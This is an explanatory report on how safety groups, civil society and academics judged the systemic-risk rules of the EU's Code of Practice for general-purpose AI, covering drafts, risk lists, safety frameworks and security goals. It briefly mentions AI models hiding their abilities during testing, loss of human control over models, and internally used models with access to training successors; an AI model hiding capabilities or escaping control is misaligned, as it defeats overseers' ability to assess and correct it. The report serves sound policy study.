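# How AI safety groups, civil society and academics judged the systemic risk rules in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

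## The Code, its drafts and the groups that judged it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a "provider". Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern all providers. The third, on safety and security, concerns only providers of the most capable models. AI safety organisations, rights groups, academics and legislators commented on that chapter while it was in draft and have continued to judge it since.

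### What Article 55 requires

The Act classifies the most capable models as "GPAI models with systemic risk". It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on them. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

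The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives the providers of these models four duties:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether the risks come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models.
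- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article has no list of risks, no criteria for an adequate evaluation and no level at which a remaining risk becomes tolerable. In most EU product law, standards bodies fill such gaps with harmonised standards, detailed technical rules that the Commission requests and then adopts. The legislators instead provided for a code of practice, to serve until standards exist. Laura Caroli, a former adviser on AI policy in the European Parliament, explained why in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. The duties had to apply within twelve months of the Act's entry into force, and standards take much longer. Only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold, and few companies had a risk management system that a standards body could have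 codified.

### The Code's legal force

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a model with systemic risk must meet Article 55. Commentators disagree about what signing adds. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* said that companies following the Code gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume they comply. A law firm's note on Mondaq used almost the same phrase. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2025), warned that the Code is no "safe harbour". Caroli wrote that the effect would resemble a presumption, although in law only a harmonised standard can confer one.

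The wording of Article 55(2) supports the more cautious readers. Providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Compliance with such a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Because the presumption applies only to standards, a signatory has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still disagree.

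The opposing view once had some support in Article 56 of the EU AI Act. As first passed, paragraph 6 allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a binding executive measure, and so give it "general validity within the Union". Caroli based her comparison with standards on that sentence. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, deleted it. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit, and publishes the result. The legislators explained in recital 41 that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital only explains a law, but this one agrees with the operative text of Article 55.

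Article 55(2), which the Omnibus did not change, still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 addresses this by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code "assessed as adequate". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported the Commission's confirmation on 1 August 2025 that this Code had passed that assessment.

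Signing still has considerable practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Other providers must report their own measures to the AI Office and explain how these comply with the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore likely to be a benchmark even for companies that reject it. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years.

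### From the first draft to the final text

Caroli wrote that the AI Office at first leaned towards drafting behind closed doors, but opened the process under public and political pressure. It put 13 independent experts in charge as chairs and vice-chairs, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). About 1,000 participants attended the first plenary on 30 September 2024. More than two-thirds were academics or individual experts, 21 percent came from industry and 4 percent from model providers. Later totals differ, with the Commission reporting over 1,000 stakeholders and Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) more than 1,400.

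The participants divided into four working groups. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three produced the rules on systemic risk: Working Group 2 on identifying and assessing risks, Working Group 3 on technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 on risk management and governance inside AI companies.

Model providers also had their own workshops with the AI Office. Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the unfiltered exchanges would happen there, given how few providers sat in the plenary. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, later said there had been more than ten such workshops. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) objected that civil society had no equivalent. In March 2025, however, the Commission had announced that the chairs planned extra workshops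 for civil society organisations and for downstream industry. If these took place, civil society had fewer workshops than providers rather than none.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, with two weeks for comments. It contained measures, sub-measures and open questions, but no performance indicators yet. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December 2024. In it, the chairs added detail and reworked their approach to proportionality. They warned that unchanged passages were not necessarily settled, since they might not have reached them yet. The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described it as more streamlined, with 16 commitments on safety and security.

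The final version, due in May, came out on 10 July with ten commitments. Drafters can merge commitments without removing their content, so the lower number doesn't show how much was cut. Only a comparison of the measures under the commitments can show what was removed.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since 2 August 2026, and for models that were on the market before the duties began, it will be able to do so from 2 August 2027. No later law has moved these dates. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by what a system is for, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not amend the provision that fixes the date for GPAI models. In July 2025, 46 European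 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules.

### The commitments and the signatories

Under the ten commitments, a signatory adopts a safety and security framework, its written policy for managing systemic risk (1). It identifies the systemic risks of its model, including four that every signatory must assess (2), analyses each one (3), and decides whether they are acceptable before it proceeds (4). It applies safety mitigations (5) and protects the model against unauthorised access and theft (6). It sends the AI Office a model report, which documents how it applied the framework to that model (7). It assigns responsibility for systemic risk within the company (8), reports serious incidents (9), and keeps records and publishes summaries where these help to reduce risk (10).

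In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs explained that they had written it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk duties. They feared that the computing threshold would soon make that assumption wrong, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or find other ways to narrow the group.

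By September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also includes much smaller firms and does not show which signatories have a model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the chapter covers. TechInformed had counted over 25 signatories early on.

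Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported on 31 July 2025. It has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its executive Joel Kaplan announced the decision on 18 July 2025, writing that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed found no Chinese company on the early list of signatories, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the later one. A provider that does not sign is still subject to Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk and is on the EU market.

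### The reviewers

AI safety organisations are mainly concerned about severe harm from the most capable models, and whether anyone except the developer checks for it. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a small Paris organisation, argued in its July 2026 newsletter, *Attachez vos ceintures*, that AI models face no mandatory independent evaluation and that developers grade themselves against thresholds of acceptable risk that they have set. CeSIA was criticising the AI Act's regime as a whole, but the Code supplies much of that regime's detail.

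CeSIA also contributed to the Code. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, lists contributions to all three drafting rounds in his CV, Segerie (2026), and says the final version includes CeSIA recommendations verbatim. He is now an official evaluator for the AI Office on harmful manipulation, until 2028.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also took part in the drafting. On 10 July 2025, Risto Uuk, its head of EU policy and research, and Caroli wrote that the Code had been "substantially weakened" from earlier versions, citing warnings from EU lawmakers and a civil society coalition. Their article appeared hours before the Commission released the final text, though participants had seen an overview of it at the closing plenary a week earlier. Their remark is therefore better evidence of how participants saw the last months of drafting than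 of what the published chapter contains. Overall, the article defended the Code against companies that wanted a delay. Three weeks later the institute published *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain summary of every measure, which does not include this criticism.

Rights and consumer organisations start from the people AI products affect, and give more weight to fundamental rights and the flow of information. For example, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, described its priorities in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* as transparency that helps people detect AI-generated content, a healthy information environment and robust protection of rights. Much of that is closer to the transparency chapter than to the systemic risk chapter, which helps to explain why such groups and the safety organisations could find different things lacking in the same Code.

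Academics and policy researchers have generally been kinder. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The think tank cep praised the first draft's principles of proportionality and durability but wanted them better implemented, with concrete examples of simplified compliance for small firms and explicit priority for freedom of expression. The chairs and vice-chairs gave the most favourable verdict, calling their own chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world".

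Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired Working Group 3, later joined the Commission's critics. On 9 July 2026 he signed an open letter to the Commission's president that called for diligent enforcement of the existing rules. CeSIA, six other European organisations and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also signed it. So did Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who had steered the AI Act through as co-rapporteur, and for whom Caroli had worked for ten years.

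## Which risks companies must assess

Article 55 lists no risks, so what providers must assess depends on the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Under that definition, a risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

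Recital 110 of the Act gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. It also lists harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) write in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the legislators took almost all of this recital from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a set of G7 commitments for AI developers. The recital's mention of discrimination supports people who want companies to assess it, but the binding article is less helpful to them because it requires systemic risks to be linked to the most advanced capabilities.

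### How the list changed

Every version of the Code had a list of risks that all signatories must assess and a looser list of further risks. Discrimination moved from the mandatory list to the looser one.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Compulsory, if large-scale and illegal |
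| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Compulsory, but not where someone misuses the model on purpose |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example to consider, which the provider assesses further only if it finds the risk systemic |

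The second draft listed one fewer risk than the first because the chairs moved automated AI research into the "loss of human oversight" category. The third draft removed discrimination outright.

The status of the looser list also changed. Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), signatories "may identify" further risks. In the second draft, they committed to considering the risks on the list. The third draft made this optional, and the final text requires it again. Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were never on the compulsory list. The first draft only included an open question about how the Code should deal with them. Of all these risks, only discrimination had ever been compulsory, though critics of the third draft often wrote that it had "downgraded" them all.

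### Speculative and documented harms

Even before discrimination was removed from the compulsory list, some reviewers objected that the list gave too much space to remote dangers. One was CDT Europe, the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation. Commenting on the first draft, it saw little evidence that current or imminent models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it found "loss of control" too vague. Discrimination came last on the list despite extensive research on bias in existing models. CDT Europe expected providers to prioritise whatever the Code listed, which would leave smaller companies with few resources for documented harms.

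CDT wanted the chairs to weigh likelihood as well as severity, and to add sexual abuse imagery and invasions of privacy as risks. It did not ask them to delete the safety risks. It also wanted the words "large-scale" and "illegal" removed from the entry on discrimination, because "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect small minorities and "illegal" relied on anti-discrimination law whose application to AI models was still unclear. The second draft kept both words.

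Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft from the company behind a leading platform for sharing AI models, objected to four of the six compulsory risks:

- CBRN risks were a remote concern.
- Persuasion and manipulation depended too much on context for anyone to evaluate them in the model alone.
- Loss of control had no clear definition or threat model.
- Automated AI research was not in itself a risk, although it might contribute to others.

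Hugging Face considered cyber offence and discrimination better grounded. CDT had taken the same view of discrimination but had classed cyber offence as speculative. Hugging Face worried most about unintended harm from careless commercial use, such as a widespread outage caused by faulty AI-generated code.

After the third draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) repeated most of this. Its opening summary mentions two problematic categories, but the body rejects three of the four: CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Hugging Face considered only cyber offence concrete enough to measure and mitigate, and proposed moving the other three to the optional list, at least until the Code's next review. It argued that without a scientific consensus on how to test for these risks, small and open developers could not prove that they had been diligent, while large companies could always produce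 results that looked relevant.

Hugging Face speaks for open developers, who would bear these costs. Its claim that the dangers were remote was also about the models of 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones are now on the market. The objection about testing applies however remote the risks are, because even a serious risk is hard to regulate if nobody agrees how to measure it.

### The dispute over the third draft

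The drafters based their case for making discrimination and other rights risks optional on the definition of systemic risk. If a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, a harm that older and weaker models cause just as readily is not systemic, however serious. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that this creates a two-stage test, in which a model must first qualify as having systemic risk and each of its risks must then qualify separately. CDT thought the scale of a model's impact should be enough, because the Act recognises that risks grow with reach as well as capability.

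The lawmakers who had negotiated the Act, including Benifei, made a related point in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president. They wrote that the draft confused the test for designating a model with the risks its provider must then assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in the systemic risk class, but once it does, its provider must assess all serious risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society. They had never intended to make part of that assessment voluntary. Rights groups, academics and policy organisations endorsed this reading days later in a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

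The text of the Act supports the drafters. Article 3(65) attaches the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" to the risk, while Article 51 deals with classifying models. The negotiators' letter is good evidence of what they meant, but it can't replace the words they adopted. The negotiators' best textual support is in Article 51, which lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones, taking account of its number of users. If only risks from frontier capabilities count, the provider of such a model might have very little to assess. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Commission could have designated it even though its developer's figures put it below the computing threshold.

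The drafters also had to assume that risks to fundamental rights do not generally come from high-impact capabilities. CDT answered with research in which larger models processed African-American English better but could also show more prejudice against it. This finding counts against excluding all risks to rights as a class, although it covers only one kind of bias and doesn't show that every such risk grows with capability.

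Another part of the drafters' case was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply only to certain uses. They require the developer of such a system to manage the risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or through technical information, which may exclude a bias inside somebody else's model.
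- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models is outside it.
- The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and contains no assessment of fundamental rights.
- The General Data Protection Regulation can apply to models, but European data protection authorities decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

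CDT added that the draft did not require model providers to tell downstream firms how they had checked their data for bias. Those firms would have to deal with bias without the information needed to find it. This is the critics' strongest reply, and it has become more forceful since the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. But it weakens the drafters' reassurance more than their reading of Article 3(65), because a gap in other laws does not by itself make a risk systemic.

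CDT and the joint letter's signatories also objected that the draft departed from international practice, which Article 56 requires the drafters to take into account. They cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Bengio, which covers bias and privacy. CDT overstated the contrast when it wrote that the draft left out environmental risk altogether, since the optional list that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reproduced includes it.

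The last argument for the draft was that compliance would be easier if the Code followed the safety frameworks that many companies already had. *Civil society's urgent warning* replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Companies had been choosing which risks to cover, and the letter said the draft would turn risk assessment into "an optional risk selection process by model providers". The same reasoning supports a compulsory list of safety risks, since a company free to choose could leave out loss of control as easily as discrimination. Pour Demain and The Future Society, two policy organisations that work on advanced AI governance, signed the letter alongside rights groups such as ARTICLE 19.

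Hugging Face had read the same frameworks differently, suspecting that the first draft included its safety risks partly because the largest developers had already agreed to work on them. A compulsory list made this way stops companies from dropping their existing priorities but does not add the risks they had ignored.

### The compromise in Appendix 1

The final text kept the four compulsory risks and called them "specified systemic risks". The European Commission's published version defines them as follows:

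- CBRN risks come from enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious actors to develop or obtain such weapons.
- Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

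Measure 2.1 now requires a signatory to list the other risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It must base the list on five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1 gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power and sexual abuse imagery. The signatory must also consider past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office.

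The signatory then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list and identifies which are systemic. It must analyse these in the same way as the four specified risks and decide whether they are acceptable, but it has more freedom in choosing the criteria.

The critics won a duty to consider risks to rights, but the drafters kept their own reading of the definition of systemic risk. Appendix 1 lists being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, and reach as only a "contributing" one. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs also suggested that the Commission announce, as an enforcement priority, that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

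In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society, welcomed the "wider variety of systemic risks", including those to fundamental rights. It also asked for more guidance on how to identify them. WITNESS found the final definition clearer and more comprehensive but still thought the drafters had put the private sector's interests ahead of requests for stronger rights protections.

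The academics Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh were more critical. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), they called Appendix 1 a compromise with a "fundamental rights gap". Of the four specified risks, only harmful manipulation refers to fundamental rights, and only to a limited extent. They acknowledged that Measure 2.1 can still cover other rights risks, but doubted that providers and the AI Office would give them much attention in practice. Partnership on AI's request for guidance points to the same weakness, because the Code lists risks for companies to consider but gives little help in deciding which ones qualify.

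### A model that discriminates at scale

Suppose hundreds of software firms use a new model above the computing threshold to rank job applicants. The model gives lower scores to people who write in a dialect common among one ethnic group. Nobody intended this, and the provider's earlier models had a similar bias.

The second draft would have required the provider to assess the risk if the discrimination was illegal. Its entry expressly covered high-stakes automated decisions and discriminatory patterns that pass into many downstream products.

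Under the third draft, the provider would have asked whether the risk was reasonably foreseeable and whether it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It could have answered no to the second question by pointing to its earlier models, and the Code would then have required no further assessment of the bias. External assessors would not have had to correct the omission either, because their task covered only the risks the provider had identified.

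The final text makes the risk harder to ignore, because the examples that providers must draw on include non-discrimination, and Appendix 1 lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk. A provider that knows about the problem could hardly leave it off its initial list in good faith. The provider must then apply the three conditions of Article 3(65). The bias clearly spreads across the value chain, since hundreds of products inherit it. On market impact, Hacker and colleagues argued that biased hiring keeps suitable workers out of jobs, which distorts the economy as well as violating rights.

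The difficult condition is specificity, which they said people could read in at least three ways:

- The category of risk must be peculiar to the most advanced models. Discrimination then fails the test, because older models discriminate too.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Discrimination then passes if a stronger model makes the harm more likely or more severe.
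- The risk must come from a capability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. Discrimination then passes easily, because producing text would be enough.

Hacker and colleagues would have preferred the broadest reading but concluded that comparing risk levels fits the Act best. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary text or image generation as a high-impact capability. Evidence on whether bias grows with model size is mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but implicit bias appears to have increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. The three academics still concluded that discrimination at scale qualifies as a systemic risk, because the most advanced models are the most widely used and people trust them more.

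That conclusion depends largely on reach. A provider could accept all of their evidence and still decide that the bias is not specific to its model's capabilities. The Code would then not require it to analyse the risk further. The provider would have to tell the AI Office how it identified risks, and the Office could disagree with its decision. The firms selling the hiring tools will have their own duties under the Act's high-risk rules, but not before December 2027.

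## Safety frameworks as a legal expectation, and how much companies decide

After listing the risks, a provider must decide how much risk is acceptable and set this out in its safety and security framework. Before the Code, companies adopted such frameworks voluntarily and could rewrite them when they liked. Anthropic called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI called its own a Preparedness Framework. A signatory to the Code must follow its framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

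### The cycle of assessment

The final text, published by the European Commission, requires a signatory to go through four steps at least once before it places a model on the market:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and writes scenarios of how each could cause harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using background research, tests of the model, risk modelling and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
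3. It compares the results with criteria already set out in its framework and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step, or it does not go ahead.

Most of the technical work comes in the second step. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital. Risk modelling breaks this into stages, such as finding a flaw in the hospital's software, writing code to exploit it and spreading through the network. Evaluators can then test how much the model helps at each stage. They must get at least as much out of the model as such a group could, and reduce the chance that it hides its abilities during testing. Finally, the signatory estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The Code allows it to give a percentage range and a sum in euros, or to use a label such as "moderate"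 or "critical".

For the third step, the framework must define risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, and for any other systemic risk where tiers are suitable. Each tier is a measurable level of capability, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The framework also outlines the safeguards each tier would require. The signatory must leave a safety margin when it makes its decision, because the tests may have underestimated the model, the model may improve later, and users may find ways around the safeguards.

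Signatories also assess risk before and after this full cycle. During development, a signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount. After release, it must repeat the full process if something seriously undermines its earlier reasoning, such as a serious incident or access to new tools. In its framework, the signatory must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on estimates made jointly with other providers.

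A model that is no more dangerous than one already assessed needs less work. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos gave the example of a company releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company could show that Opus was safe and gave the other two similar safeguards, most of the effort would go into Opus. The comparison model can also be one released before the Code's publication, even if it has not gone through the cycle itself, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

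### Compared with earlier company practice

Reviewers who praised the chapter mostly compared it with what companies had been doing voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* said the chapter formalised practices that parts of the AI safety community had already advocated, such as publishing safety frameworks. The newsletter expected the leading companies to comply and suggested that similar US legislation might therefore no longer be a priority.

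CSET thought the chapter went far beyond current practice. It cited assessments that found almost no company policies defined thresholds for acceptable risk. Companies could therefore leave the decision about how much risk to impose on society until release, when commercial interests could easily outweigh caution. CSET also cited a report that fewer than half of the firms reviewed had described substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism.

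Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, writing in AI Frontiers, considered risk modelling and estimation the main advances. Companies had typically only compared test results with a capability threshold. A test result shows what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who might use it, how they would cause harm and whether the safeguards would stop them. Campos said that, apart from Meta, companies almost never publicly described the scenarios they were trying to prevent, so outsiders had little basis for arguing that a threshold was too high.

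The two SaferAI reviewers differed on risk tiers. Papadatos considered them a key advance because companies must decide beforehand which capabilities would be unacceptable. Campos thought this step mostly generalised what companies already did, although he welcomed the requirement that tiers be measurable. He also expected the Code to stop companies from relying on improvised safeguards. He read Anthropic's policy as allowing temporary measures if a model reached a threshold before the long-term ones were ready. The Code forbids a signatory to proceed while the risk is unacceptable, but it would still allow temporary measures that made the risk acceptable.

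Campos also made two arguments about how the Code would work over time. The first was that its structure makes it hard to game. Each detailed measure serves a broader commitment, such as keeping risks acceptable, so a company can't satisfy the Code by optimising for one measure while defeating its purpose. The Code's recitals support this argument, because they require signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. However, each company decides what "acceptable" means in the broader commitment.

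Campos's second argument was that duties would tighten as research advanced, because many of the measures refer to the "state of the art" and he expected the AI Office to update what that means periodically. A good new method might become a requirement within 8 to 12 months. The glossary supports this argument. It defines the state of the art as going beyond "best practice", which is whatever providers themselves accept as best, so companies can't keep the standard low simply by agreeing among themselves.

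That protection is strongest for risk assessment. Evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must be at least state of the art, but safety mitigations need only be "appropriate", a term that can include best practice. A recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state of the art, which leaves room for argument.

SaferAI knows this field well but also has a stake in it, because it develops risk modelling methods, advises companies and helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Ema Prović of the think tank Interface was also positive about the Code's ambition. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) called the Code the world's first major effort to turn high-level safety principles into enforceable measures, and said its success would depend on the will and capacity to enforce it.

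### "Unilateral discretion"

The Future Society was much more critical of the final text. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, it said providers had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", because they were now ultimately responsible for identifying systemic risks and setting thresholds for unacceptable risk.

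The criticism about thresholds is largely correct. The Code sets no maximum probability of harm and no capability level at which every company must stop. A signatory must explain how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, but the Code has no independent definition of "acceptable" to check that explanation against. The signatory must also state in its framework whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to proceed. It can comply by saying that they have none beyond the results of external evaluations.

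"Unilateral" is too strong a description of the rest of the process. Companies must cover the four specified risks and set measurable tiers for each one. The AI Office sees the framework and can conclude that it falls short of Article 55.

Companies could already set their own thresholds under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, which had signatories compare risks with "their pre-defined systemic risk acceptance criteria". In a complaint about lobbying, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. Whatever those companies gained from that access, they already had the power to set their own criteria in the March draft. The final commitment is slightly firmer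 than that draft, because companies must base their decision to proceed on the comparison, whereas the third draft had them use it "to inform the decision".

CSET also acknowledged that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but said that setting the criteria in advance at least prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code doesn't fully prevent this, because a company may update its framework "as appropriate" as long as it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office could object if a company raised a threshold shortly before a release, but the Code doesn't require the company to wait for an answer.

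### What a common threshold could look like

Papadatos accepted that companies keep this discretion. He wrote that thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent, but are still hard to define for every risk because AI risk management is a young field. He wanted later rules to work towards them, following industries such as aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

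The aviation limit specifies a type of harm, a maximum frequency and a unit of exposure. As a hypothetical example, Campos said in his talk that an AI company might be able to estimate a 1 to 10 percent chance of someone misusing its model to kill more than a thousand people, given certain safeguards and a certain level of capability.

To turn such an estimate into a threshold, someone would have to choose a period and a limit. The company in Campos's example could go ahead if the limit were 10 percent over the model's lifetime, but would need better safeguards or a less capable model if it were 1 percent. Even a 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths means an average of ten deaths per model, so either limit would be hard to defend in public. Campos said that some companies had probably made such estimates internally, but that none published them because of the bad publicity.

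Regulators would also have trouble checking such a figure. Aviation has a long record of accidents and near misses, and Campos credited incident reporting with much of the industry's progress on safety. Companies estimating the risk of a mass-casualty attack have to rely far more on tests and expert judgement.

Papadatos's reply is therefore a convincing reason not to impose a numerical limit for every risk at once, but a less convincing reason to let each company choose alone. The Code could have required the AI Office to approve the tiers, or set a common tier for one of the better-understood risks, without first setting numerical limits for every risk.

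### Security goals in the third draft and the final text

The Code comes closest to a common threshold in its rules on security. These rules protect a model's weights, the learned parameters that a thief would need to run a copy. The third draft set the minimum at SL3, the third level on a scale of security levels developed by RAND, an American research organisation. The final text has no named minimum. Each signatory instead defines a "Security Goal" stating which attackers it intends to resist. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explained that the appropriate security measures depend on that goal.

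| | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | RAND SL3 or equivalent | A goal set by the signatory, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders |
| Stronger attackers | Higher levels, such as SL4 or SL5, as the measures specify | "Other expected threat actors", in view of the model's current and expected capabilities |
| Assets | Unreleased weights, and other information critical to training, such as data, code and algorithmic insights | Models and their physical infrastructure, with detailed measures mainly for unreleased weights |
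| Use of RAND's work | Defines the minimum | An example of guidance for the company to compare itself with |

The change was smaller than the missing label suggests. Every signatory must plan for outside attackers, whom the glossary describes as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. Campos considered this "essentially security level three", called it a very big undertaking and doubted that companies would be ready by mid-2026.

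The final text is weaker on attackers beyond that level, particularly states. The third draft named the higher security levels that companies would have to work towards, but now each signatory decides which other attackers to expect. The security commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

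The Code's minimum requirements limit companies' choices, for example by making them cover insider threats. According to Campos, Anthropic removed these threats from one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it had changed its view of the threat, but Campos suspected that it had also found protecting against its own staff harder than expected. As a signatory, Anthropic can no longer leave insiders out of its Security Goal.

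Companies preparing their frameworks also had to keep up with the change between versions of the Code. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework in August 2025 based mainly on the final Code. An earlier METR template, based on the third draft, had included SL3 as the minimum.

### Models used inside the company

Papadatos saw a "crucial gap" in the Code's coverage of models that companies use only internally. The AI Act regulates models placed on the EU market, he wrote, so the Code doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only for its own AI research. This gap matters most for loss of control, because a company may give such a model access to its code, its computers and the training of later models.

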